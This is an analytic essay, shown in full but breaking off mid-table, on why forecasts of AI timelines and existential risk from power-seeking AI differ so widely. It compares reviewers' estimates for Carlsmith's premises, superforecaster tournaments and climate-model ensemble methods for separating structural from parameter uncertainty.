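|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
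| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

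Three more reviewers gave partial answers. An anonymous computer scientist put the total below 0.001%, the philosopher David Wallace put it at 2%, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put it above 77%. The twelve individual reviewers' estimates differ by a factor of nearly four million, with a median of about 3%. Without the two lowest estimates, the factor is still about 190.

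These people mostly used the same equation, so the spread comes largely from the numbers they put into it. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44% and Garfinkel's to 0.4%, a ratio of more than 100, yet the two never differ by more than a factor of five on any one premise. The final gap is so large because these moderate differences are all in the same direction and the equation multiplies them.

Similar totals can also hide opposite views. Wallace and the anonymous engineer both arrive at 2%. Wallace gives APS systems a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070 and, if the first three premises hold, a 95% chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage. The engineer gives the same two premises 90% and 10%.

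Some reviewers did not use the product of their premise probabilities as their overall estimate. Kokotajlo's overall estimate is 65%, 21 percentage points above what his premises imply, and one of his objections is that he distrusts multi-stage estimates. The superforecasters' median probabilities for the premises multiply to 0.2%, but their median overall estimate is 1%. A group's medians need not multiply to its median overall estimate, so this doesn't show that any one forecaster was inconsistent.

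The superforecasters' answers also depended on which milestone they were asked about. They estimated an 80% chance that APS systems would arrive by 2070, but a 40% chance for AGI. Assuming AGI arrives by then, they estimated a 6% chance that it would escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200.

### Chains of steps and separate routes

A *conjunctive* model requires several things all to happen, as Carlsmith's does. A *disjunctive* model lets any one of several things cause the outcome. The choice can change the answer severalfold with the same probabilities. Six steps at 65% each give 0.65⁶, or about 7.5%. Raising each step to 80% gives 26%. If there are three independent routes to disaster, each with a 7.5% chance, the probability that at least one leads there is:

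1 − (1 − 0.075)³ ≈ 21%

Soares argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that chains like Carlsmith's push estimates down. A forecaster who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will stay fairly close to 50% at every step, so n steps give about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Six steps give 1.6% and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between those figures, and Soares suspects that it mostly reflects the number of steps. Even a pessimist who assigns 90% to each of five steps ends up at only 59%, as *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* points out.

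The chain rule itself causes no bias. The trouble arises when forecasters don't raise the later probabilities enough after assuming that the earlier steps have gone wrong. Suppose the world is equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling AI. In an incompetent world, each of six steps goes wrong with probability 95%, and in a competent one with probability 35%. Taken separately, every step has a 65% chance of going wrong, which suggests 7.5% for all six. The correct answer is about five times higher:

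½ × 0.95⁶ + ½ × 0.35⁶ ≈ 37%

A forecaster can still reach 37% with a chain. Once the first step has gone wrong, the world is more likely to be incompetent, so the second step should get 79% and the remaining four 88%, 92%, 94% and 95%. Soares argues that later probabilities should become this extreme, and few people are comfortable writing down numbers that high.

It is hard to tell how much this bias affected Carlsmith. He also wrote a three-premise version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But he had tried to keep his numbers consistent across versions, so the match is only weak evidence that the number of premises made no difference. Soares, who wrote his figures down quickly, got 77% with three premises and 69% with six. The drop is in the direction he predicted, but eight percentage points explain very little of the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's.

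Carlsmith accepted part of the objection. He was considering a higher figure for disempowerment, since a world that has already let AI do a trillion dollars of damage probably handles AI badly. But he thinks some of the uncertainties are largely independent. How hard alignment is technically, for instance, does not depend on when AI arrives or how well institutions respond. And some claims really do need many steps, so it is right to multiply the probabilities, as when estimating the chance that someone wins the lottery and is struck by lightning soon afterwards.

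Soares prefers to apply the chain to survival as well. Suppose survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, an easy alignment problem and a competent research community. Someone who assigns these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gets a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of disaster. The numbers are only illustrative, but no more extreme than Carlsmith's. Carlsmith replied that the result depends on whether survival requires all three conditions. For example, a less competent community might still solve an easy problem.

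In a 2022 essay, *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares lists more than a dozen things that have to go right and puts the chance of ruin above 90%. He concedes that a very good technical solution could make up for poor coordination, and that a world able to solve one problem is more likely to solve the others. Humanity's chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of the separate chances. A commenter, titotal, objected that the list assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. A modeler who leaves a premise out of a chain in effect assigns it a probability of 100%.

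Adding up the risks from separate routes to disaster can cause the opposite error, because the routes may overlap. The three routes of six steps each, at 65% a step, have a combined risk of 21% if they share no steps. If they share their first three steps, such as the arrival of powerful AI and the incentive to build it, the risk is 17%. If they share five, it is 11%, and if they are all the same route, it is 7.5%. Carlsmith thinks nearly every plausible story of this kind of catastrophe includes his early premises, and doubts that the routes without them account for anything close to half of the risk.

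In his review, Lifland identified another reason why estimates based on Carlsmith's premises may be too low. The premises can lead readers to picture one AI system, or a few, and ask whether they will take over. But many companies and governments may eventually be able to build such systems, and safety requires a lasting situation in which none of them deploys a dangerous one. The six premises allow for this because they cover any deployed system, but readers can easily give too little weight to the number of chances for something to go wrong.

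### Varying the parameters and varying the structure

For *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, the health economist Alex Bates searched the forums where many AI forecasters publish and found eleven models clear enough to reproduce. These were Carlsmith's model and ten reviews that put different numbers into it. All eleven had the same structure, so combining their estimates could not show how much risk estimates vary between structures.

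Bates surveyed 42 forum readers about a version of the chain that assumes AI will be invented and counts only disasters caused by AI outside human control. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers. The survey implied a risk of 18.7% without this sampling, but Bates's best estimate with it was 1.6%. Slightly more than half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or higher.

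The results cluster at the low end because one low probability in a chain can make the whole product low, and a high probability at another step cannot offset it. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% leaves the result unchanged.

That explains the shape of the distribution, but the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes mostly from the choice of average. The ordinary average of the simulations was around 15%. Bates's 1.6% is a geometric mean of the odds, which gives the many low results much more influence. A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk* questioned whether this average, taken over possible worlds, is the right probability of catastrophe. If a fair coin decides whether the risk is 1% or 49%, the overall risk is 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. Geometric averages are easier to justify for combining several people's opinions about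 the same risk. But Bates's simulations mix answers from different respondents, so most of them don't match any one person's opinion.

The mixing also lowers the ordinary average. People who are pessimistic about one premise tend to be pessimistic about others, and random mixing breaks up those combinations. In the table of reviewers, nine individuals other than Carlsmith gave all six figures, and the products of their own figures average about 11%. If the figure for each premise instead comes from a randomly chosen reviewer, the average falls to 5.6%. Bates acknowledged that the method handles such correlations badly.

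Another forum critic argued that Bates had explored the numbers thoroughly but only within one highly conjunctive structure, and that a wider range of structures would give a higher risk. Bates agreed that structural uncertainty needed its own analysis, and that the risk of something going badly wrong with AI was substantially above 1.6%. Bates was less sure that other structures would raise the narrower risk of AI escaping human control. In a model with more routes to disaster, for example, people might deliberately misuse AI before it could escape. Bates had tried merging some of the steps, which made very low results somewhat rarer but hardly changed the geometric mean. This was a limited test, because the merged model still required every remaining step to occur.

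Bates's other analysis changes the structure of Carlsmith's model. Carlsmith's chain does not include when events happen, so it cannot represent a solution to alignment that arrives in time to prevent a catastrophe. In Bates's version, the outcome depends on which of three events comes first: an AI catastrophe, an unrelated disaster such as a nuclear war, or a solution that makes AI completely safe. Each run draws the time between events from survey answers, while the probability of each event stays fixed at the survey average.

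The risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was 9.8% in the original structure and 6.7% in the race, about a third lower. The survey's median dates were between 2054 and 2057 for catastrophe and 2060 for the solution, so a model that used only the medians would always have the solution arrive a few years too late. But about a fifth of the respondents expected the solution first, and the race takes their answers into account. When Bates moved the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070, the risk roughly halved, because there was more time to find a solution.

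Part of the reduction is not reassuring, because it comes from runs in which another disaster happened first. The model also treats alignment as a single discovery that removes the risk entirely, and assumes that this discovery depends mainly on time rather than money or expertise. Bates notes that Carlsmith's simpler chain avoids these assumptions. Modelling the race also required new inputs, since the original chain could not have used the survey's dates for a solution to alignment.

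Cutting the estimate by a third is a large effect for a change that left every step's probability the same, but it is small compared with the disagreement among Carlsmith's reviewers. If this were the only plausible change of structure, most of the spread in catastrophe estimates would come from differences in parameter values. But it is only one alternative, which Bates chose because other people had already worked out the idea. A full model based on Soares's list of requirements for survival could raise the estimate by much more than this change lowered it.

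### Experts and superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether argument could reduce this kind of disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, many of whom specialised in particular threats. Participants forecast and debated risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change in four stages. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

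The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about an eighth of that. The groups still disagreed after months of debate. Participants did not have to use any particular model, so we cannot tell from the medians whether the groups disagreed about how a catastrophe would happen or only about how likely it was. Extinction is also a narrower outcome than Carlsmith's existential catastrophe, so the 3% is not directly comparable with his 5%.

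The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared participants' accuracy on 38 questions whose answers are now known with their views of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so giving more weight to the more accurate forecasters would not have favoured either a high or a low estimate of extinction risk.

The institute later organised a smaller project for 22 people who already disagreed strongly about AI. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The organisers chose people from opposite ends of the debate, so the ratio of more than 160 between these estimates does not measure the spread of expert opinion in general. The project could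 test whether careful discussion brings such people closer, and neither group moved substantially towards the other.

Participants also looked for *cruxes*, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. Learning the answer to one of the best cruxes they found would, on average, narrow the twenty-point gap by about one percentage point.

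## The view that the spread measures structural uncertainty, or part of it

The concerned and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial project disagreed almost as much at the end as at the beginning. One explanation for such lasting disagreement is that the evidence allows more than one answer. Competent teams have built defensible models with different structures, and nobody can yet rule most of them out. On this view, the range of the models' answers shows roughly how uncertain researchers are about structure.

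A single model cannot measure structural uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from its design. Tebaldi and Knutti (2007) explain in *The use of the multi-model ensemble in probabilistic climate projections* that varying a model's parameters, however widely, would hardly capture it. With unlimited time, a careful modeler would build every defensible version of the model and look at all the results. An *ensemble*, a set of models whose forecasts researchers compare or combine, does part of this.

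Checking the models against the past often fails to narrow the range. Most climate models reproduce the present climate reasonably well and show realistic warming over the twentieth century, yet they diverge substantially over the twenty-first, even with the same greenhouse gas emissions. Tebaldi and Knutti explain that past warming depends on how strongly the climate responds to heating, how much heat the ocean takes up, and how large the heating was. A model that responds too strongly can therefore still match the record if its ocean absorbs too much heat. Similarly, the two extensions of METR's trend fit past data about equally well, so the fit gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

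### Broad timelines

Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, applies this kind of reasoning to the arrival of advanced AI. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Both camps take account of the evidence. People with long timelines used to say that there was no sign of AGI in the next 30 years, and many of them now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20. The camps still disagree despite that shift, and Ord concludes that most people should have a broad probability distribution rather than short or long timelines.

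Ord gives two reasons. First, anyone who settles on a narrow range of years has to assume that their own view is very likely to be clearer than that of an equally well-informed person who disagrees, although among equals the other person sees more clearly half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no individual is in a good position to judge all of their evidence. Second, many of the experts have broad distributions themselves. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028 and his median is 2030, but his 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. Every leading forecast that Epoch AI summarised in 2023 had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide.

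Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years, for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

The first reason depends on the assumption that the forecasters are equals. Someone who has found a serious mistake in a model has good grounds for trusting it less, however capable its builders are. But few people can check the economics, computer science and statistics of all the leading forecasts, so the assumption is reasonable for most readers.

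The second reason shows a problem with measuring uncertainty by the distance between forecasts. Kokotajlo's and Erdil's medians are 15 years apart, though for somewhat different milestones, while Kokotajlo's 80% interval alone covers more than 23 years. A reader who looked only at the medians would miss most of the uncertainty that Kokotajlo reports. In terms of the law of total variance, the medians partly reflect the variance between forecasters but not the variance within each forecast.

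Some of the apparent disagreement may not reflect uncertainty. Ord suggests that people often describe different parts of similar distributions. Those who worry about catastrophe point out that AI could transform the world within a few years, and more conservative commentators reply that 10 to 20 years is more likely. Both statements are true of Ord's own distribution. Expert forecasts also cannot show how much of the disagreement is about structure, because each expert's distribution combines models with personal judgement. Researchers have to run different models on the same inputs to find that out.

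### The precedent from climate science

Climate scientists have done this for decades. Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, took 15 climate models that different groups had run under the same three scenarios for future emissions, which gave 45 predictions of temperature up to 2100. They fitted a smooth curve to each prediction and then calculated three variances:

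1. *Internal variability* is the variance of the natural fluctuations around the smooth curves.
2. *Model uncertainty* is the variance between the models' curves under the same scenario, averaged over the three scenarios.
3. *Scenario uncertainty* is the variance between the average curves for the three scenarios.

Because every model received the same emissions, differences between models within a scenario come from the models themselves. Hawkins and Sutton contrast their result with an earlier study that varied one parameter in a single simple model. They class that variation as parameter uncertainty rather than structural uncertainty.

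The importance of each source changes with time. For regional temperatures over the next decade, internal variability accounts for 40% to 60% of the uncertainty in most places. By the fourth decade, model uncertainty is the largest source almost everywhere and makes up more than 70% of the variance at high latitudes. By the ninth decade, the choice of emissions scenario is the largest source over much of the globe. Separating the sources is useful because better science can reduce model uncertainty, but future emissions depend on what people decide. AI forecasters could use the same distinction, since research might settle how time horizons depend on computation, while future spending on chips depends on companies and investors.

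The two forecasts from METR's record are enough for a very small version of this calculation. Each cell gives the forecast year in which AI can complete one-month tasks with a 50% success rate.

| Structure | Computation grows at its old pace | Growth in computation slows | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon follows time | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| Horizon follows computation | 2029 | 2033 | 2031 |
| Mean | 2029 | 2031 | 2030 |

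With equal weights, the variance between the models is 0 in the first scenario and 4 in the second, an average of 2. The variance between the scenario means is 1. The total is 3, so two-thirds of the uncertainty appears to be structural. But if we start with the models, the variance between their means is 1 and the average variance between scenarios is 2, so only one-third appears to be structural. The total is still 3, as Chaudhuri and colleagues would predict.

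The split is ambiguous because the four-year gap appears only when the new structure and the slowdown occur together. Hawkins and Sutton can add the variances of their three sources because they assume the sources do not interact, an assumption that fails badly here.

AI forecasting also lacks an agreed set of scenarios. The climate method therefore supports only the narrower claim that the differences remaining after researchers match the models' inputs reflect structural uncertainty.

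Even for climate models, Hawkins and Sutton say each of their three estimates is probably a lower limit. They also warn that they measured the variance of the predictions ("spread"), not of the prediction errors ("skill"). In weather forecasting, researchers can compare spread with skill every day, and the relationship is rarely simple.

### Why the spread may be only a minimum

The organisers of a climate model comparison ask for results from any group willing to contribute, and the groups that take part are those with the interest, funding and computers to do so. Climate scientists call the result an *ensemble of opportunity*. Tebaldi and Knutti point out that it is neither a systematic nor a random sample of possible models, so the next ensemble could have a different distribution even if nobody had learned anything new about the climate.

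Such an ensemble may also be too narrow. Modelers adjust their models to match observations, and once they are satisfied, they rarely look for another set of parameters that fits equally well but predicts something different. An ensemble is therefore a "collection of best guesses", as Knutti (2007) put it in a lecture, not an attempt to explore the extremes. The UN climate science panel's *Fourth Assessment Report* (IPCC, 2007) adds that limited resources prevent these ensembles from covering all possible model designs.

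In the large climate models of 2007, *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, ranged from about 2.0 to 4.5°C. Other researchers had estimated it from observations, using simpler models or many variants of one large model. Most of them found a substantial probability that it was above 4.5°C, perhaps as high as 6°C or more. Tebaldi and Knutti concluded that the range across the large models was probably a minimum for the full range of uncertainty.

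Stainforth, Allen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions* (2007), using 408 versions of a single climate model. With carbon dioxide doubled, the change in winter rainfall around the Mediterranean ranged from a 28% fall to a 20% rise. They call such a range "a lower bound on the maximum range of uncertainty". Further experiments can widen the range but cannot narrow it, because the existing results remain.

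Stainforth and colleagues draw no conclusions from where the results cluster within the range, because the clustering depends on arbitrary choices. For example, one parameter in their model is the speed at which ice falls through clouds. A modeler could instead use the inverse, the time that ice stays in a cloud, and get identical simulations. But sampling evenly from a range of speeds gives a very different distribution of results from sampling evenly from the corresponding range of times.

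The same thing happens with AI time horizons. Suppose two forecasters know only that the horizon doubles every 4 to 12 months. The first treats every doubling time in that range as equally likely. Her median is 8 months, so AI takes about 4 years and 3 months to go from two-hour tasks to one-month tasks. The second expresses the range as one to three doublings a year and treats every rate in it as equally likely. His median is two doublings a year, or one every 6 months, so the same progress takes about 3 years and 2 months. Their median forecasts differ by more than a year, although they have the same information.

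The published AI models are also an ensemble of opportunity. A few organisations built most of them, and people who think AGI is a century away have little reason to spend a year simulating how quickly it will take off. Models with late AGI dates are therefore probably underrepresented, though Davidson's semi-informative priors, with a median after 2100, are an exception.

The spread can also be too wide. Moravec's 1988 model predicted human-level AI in 2010. Adding it to an ensemble today would extend the range by many years without representing anything that researchers are still unsure about. The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data has also lost most of its support. A range is a lower bound on structural uncertainty only if every model in it is still a serious candidate. Stainforth and colleagues accept this, and would exclude models that perform substantially worse than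 the best available ones. Researchers often find it harder to agree on which AI models to exclude.

### Ancestry

An ensemble also tends to be narrow when its models are developed from one another. *Climate model genealogy* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013) compares a new generation of climate models with the previous one and reports that most of the new models are closely tied to their predecessors and that some also share ideas and code with other models. The new models agreed better with observations, but they were not independent of each other or of the older generation.

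Kuma et al. (2023) later traced the origins of the atmospheric physics code in climate models, the part that probably contributes most to uncertainty about climate sensitivity. According to Eos, a science news magazine, their family tree covered 167 models and had 12 main families. Models in the same family often behaved similarly. Average climate sensitivity differed between two successive generations of models, but weighting the models by family removed part of the difference. Some of the apparent change in scientific opinion therefore came from which families contributed more models.

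Models can become alike even when modelers don't copy each other's code. Stainforth and colleagues mention that climate modelers read the same textbooks and each other's papers, and that limits on computing power force all of them to leave out the same fine detail. Agreement between models therefore deserves less confidence than it would if the models were independent. Agreement between models built on very different assumptions still deserves more confidence than agreement between similar ones.

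Nobody has published a family tree of AI forecasts, but the main connections are easy to find.

| Shared element | Forecasts that share it |
|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | AI 2027 timelines, AI Futures Model, Whitfill and colleagues' two forecasts |
| Distribution for the training requirement | Bio Anchors, Full Takeoff Model |
| Gradual automation of tasks, with diminishing returns to research | Full Takeoff Model, AI Futures Model |
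| The AI Futures Project | AI 2027 timelines, AI 2027 takeoff forecast, AI Futures Model |
| Davidson as an author | Semi-informative priors, Full Takeoff Model, work with Houlden on software explosions |
| No separate limit on training data | Full Takeoff Model, GATE, AI Futures Model |

Bio Anchors, the Full Takeoff Model and the AI Futures Model are closer to successive versions of one model than to three independent models. Some people also forecast both timelines and risk. Kokotajlo and Lifland work on the AI Futures Project's timelines and takeoff models, and both reviewed Carlsmith's report on catastrophic risk. Their overall risk estimates were the two highest among reviewers who gave a probability for every premise. If the same belief about AI leads them to expect both early dates and high risk, the agreement between their timelines and their risk estimates adds no independent support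 to either.

Models by the same author can give very different answers. Davidson's semi-informative priors and Full Takeoff Model have medians for AGI more than half a century apart because they use different structures and evidence. The connections in the table are a reason to suspect that models share errors, but the number of connections does not show how strongly those errors are shared.

When several models all start from METR's time horizons, their differences are easier to attribute to structure, just as in climate comparisons where all the models receive the same emissions. But the spread is then a less complete measure of overall uncertainty, because it leaves out errors in the shared data. If METR's tasks are a poor guide to real work, all of these models are wrong, and the spread between them doesn't reflect it.

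Omissions that all the models share are harder to notice. Stainforth and colleagues imagine someone visiting South Africa after a lifetime in Spain. The visitor expects different speed limits but assumes that everyone drives on the right, and could be killed by that mistake. Considering a wider range of speed limits would not help. They add that climate modelers may be in a worse position, because they have thought of the equivalent of driving on the left and chosen to ignore it.

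Training data is roughly such a case. Forecasters know that it may run short, but three of the main models leave the limit out, so comparing them would not reveal the problem. The AI Futures Project forecaster who allowed for it had to rely on personal judgement.

### How much shared errors matter

Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, give a formula for what the spread leaves out. They work on economic forecasts and divide each forecaster's error into a part that is common to everyone and a part that is the forecaster's own. This gives:

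forecast uncertainty = disagreement + variance of common shocks

An error that all the models share shifts every forecast by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the spread. Suppose ten models forecast the year of an AI milestone. The errors specific to each model have a variance of 10, which produces a spread with a standard deviation of about 3.2 years. The shared errors have a variance of 15. The total variance of each forecast is then 10 + 15 = 25, a standard deviation of 5 years. Using the spread to measure uncertainty would leave out 60% of that variance.

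Ord's essay gives examples of possible common shocks. By 2035 an investment bubble may have burst and brought down the leading AI companies, or China may have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its largest source of chips. Either event would delay AI in almost any model that depends on growing computation. Such events become more likely over longer periods, so the spread should be a better guide for milestones a year or two away than for those expected in the 2040s. Lahiri and Sheng likewise find that how reliably disagreement measures uncertainty depends on the length of the forecast and how stable conditions are. Their second term is also the variance that forecasters *perceive*, and a shock that nobody has thought of is missing from both terms.

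The same figures can be used to calculate how much information the ten models provide together. The common part is 15 out of 25, so the correlation r between any two models' errors is 0.6. When forecasts are equally accurate and equally correlated, n of them are worth this many independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 10 ÷ 6.4, or about 1.6, independent forecasts, because averaging reduces only the models' own errors. The variance from those errors falls from 10 to 1, but the common variance stays at 15. The average therefore has a variance of 16, compared with 25 for a single forecast, and 25 ÷ 16 is also about 1.6. This is a simple case of the result in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent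 ones.

| Correlation | 3 forecasts | 10 forecasts | 100 forecasts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The upper limit is 1/r, however many forecasts there are. In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) call it surprising how little another expert usually adds when the experts are correlated.

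Ignoring the correlation leads to serious overconfidence. An analyst who treated the ten models as independent would divide the standard deviation of 3.2 years by the square root of ten and report that their average was accurate to within about one year, when the true figure is four years. Nobody can yet measure the correlation for AI risk models, because that requires comparing their forecasts with the dates when the milestones arrive, but it is probably well above zero because the models share data and ancestry.

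### Agreement among language models

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, November 2026) contains an extreme case of agreement without independence. Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, using the same wording as an earlier survey of AI researchers.

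| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

If a narrow spread meant little uncertainty, the language models' answers would be far more informative about this risk than the researchers' answers. If the 241 answers were independent forecasts, they would estimate the average to within about 0.3 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.6, they would provide only as much information as 1.7 independent forecasts, barely more than ten models with the same correlation would.

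Kauk does not consider the answers independent. They probably reflect what people have written about the risk, including published surveys of experts, and choices developers made when training the models to behave well. Surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters appeared in 18% of the models' explanations. So the models may agree largely because they were trained on similar texts. A reader who asked several models could come to believe in a consensus that does not exist among human experts.

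Some of the differences between the models' answers might be informative. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive, which are usually more capable. The newer half of the models also agreed more closely than the older half, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points instead of 5.5. Kauk thinks AI systems may be beginning to understand their own abilities, but newer models may agree more closely because they share more training data or have similar training methods. The study cannot distinguish these explanations. One test would be to train models without the published estimates and see whether they still gave about 10%.

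Human forecasters differ much more, and many of them have built their own models. But they read each other's work, and a number that appears often can start to look like the reasonable answer. When a new estimate of AI risk is close to the earlier ones, it helps to know whether its author had seen them.

### The chance that the whole argument is wrong

Even a perfect measure of correlation would leave out the possibility that every available model rests on a mistake. Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg dealt with this problem in 2010, for estimates of very unlikely disasters. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, then:

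P(X) = P(A) × P(X | A) + P(not A) × P(X | not A)

Suppose a model's estimate of the risk of catastrophe is 1%, but there is a 10% chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 10%. The total risk is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%, almost double the model's estimate. More than half of this total comes from the case where the argument is flawed.

This adjustment matters most for low estimates. With the same two figures, the median superforecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI more than triples, from 0.38% to 1.3%. Kokotajlo's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe falls by less than a tenth, from 65% to 59.5%. A very low estimate of AI risk therefore requires either great confidence in the argument behind it or a good reason to think that the risk would still be low if the argument failed.

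The formula needs only one model, but both added figures are judgements. Doubling the chance of a flaw to 20% would raise the result from 1.9% to 2.8%. To estimate the risk if the argument fails, a forecaster can look at other models' predictions, as long as those models would not fail for the same reason.

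## The view that the spread comes mostly from inputs, definitions and judgement

According to a second view, most of the spread would disappear if modelers used the same data, defined the milestone the same way and reported exactly what their models produced. A difference between two forecasts is a sign of structural uncertainty only if both models forecast the same thing from the same information, and on this view they seldom do.

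Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE show how much the data can matter. With its original best-guess settings, the Full Takeoff Model predicted AGI six years later than GATE did. With newer data and the same equations, it predicted AGI at least five years earlier than GATE did. The original gap was therefore misleading evidence about which model's structure gives the later date. The remaining gap could come from how GATE determines investment, or from settings that differ between the models for no structural reason.

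### One name for several milestones

Forecasts of "AGI" or "human-level AI" often concern different events. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Of these, 1,714 estimated when unaided machines would be able to accomplish every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. Another 774 estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116.

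Since occupations consist largely of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Yet the researchers put the automation of all occupations 69 years after the automation of all tasks, and the gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The gap was much smaller at the early end of the forecasts, which reached a 10% chance in 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

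Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had much the same evidence and the same theories about AI. Structural uncertainty can't explain a 69-year difference between them. The change from tasks to occupations may not explain all of it either, because the questions differed in other ways. Only the task question had respondents assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the occupation question, respondents had thought about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Some of them may also have estimated when employers would adopt AI, although the question was about feasibility.

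The form of the question affected the answers even when the definition stayed the same. Some respondents gave the year in which a milestone would reach a stated probability, and others gave the probability for a stated year. For the task milestone, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second.

Answers about very unlikely events can be far more sensitive to how the question is asked. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), an online critique, the institute asked people in 2023 for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered in percentages. It was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The examples may have lowered the answers.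 A comparison of published risk estimates would not normally show which format each forecaster used.

A precise definition can bring groups' forecasts close together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined AGI as a system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, the median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Neither group was necessarily confident, though. The experts gave a 25% chance of a date by 2039 and a 25% chance of one after 2065.

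### Parameters set by intuition

A model can have public equations and data and still depend heavily on a number that its author chose by intuition. Kokotajlo is unsure whether an Automated Coder (AC) needs a time horizon of one month at 80% success or of 100 years. The second horizon is about ten doublings longer than the first. If each doubling takes seven months, the choice moves the forecast date by six years, more than the four years between Whitfill and colleagues' two structures. At four months per doubling, it still moves the date by almost three and a half years.

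Modelers can also use intuition in place of a measurement they already have. The commenter titotal objected that the AI 2027 forecasters had used their own judgement of when AI would reach the top of RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, instead of the curve they had fitted to its scores. One of the forecasters defended adjusting parameters by intuition. This is reasonable if the forecaster knows something that the curve leaves out. But someone who compares the finished model with another will probably attribute the effect of that judgement to the equations.

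The AI Futures Project has published enough detail to take one such comparison apart. With median parameters, its April 2025 model put the superhuman coder in January 2027, and its December model put it in December 2031. The group attributes the five years to these changes:

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend | About 1 year later |
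| Slower projected growth in computation and staff | About 1 year later |
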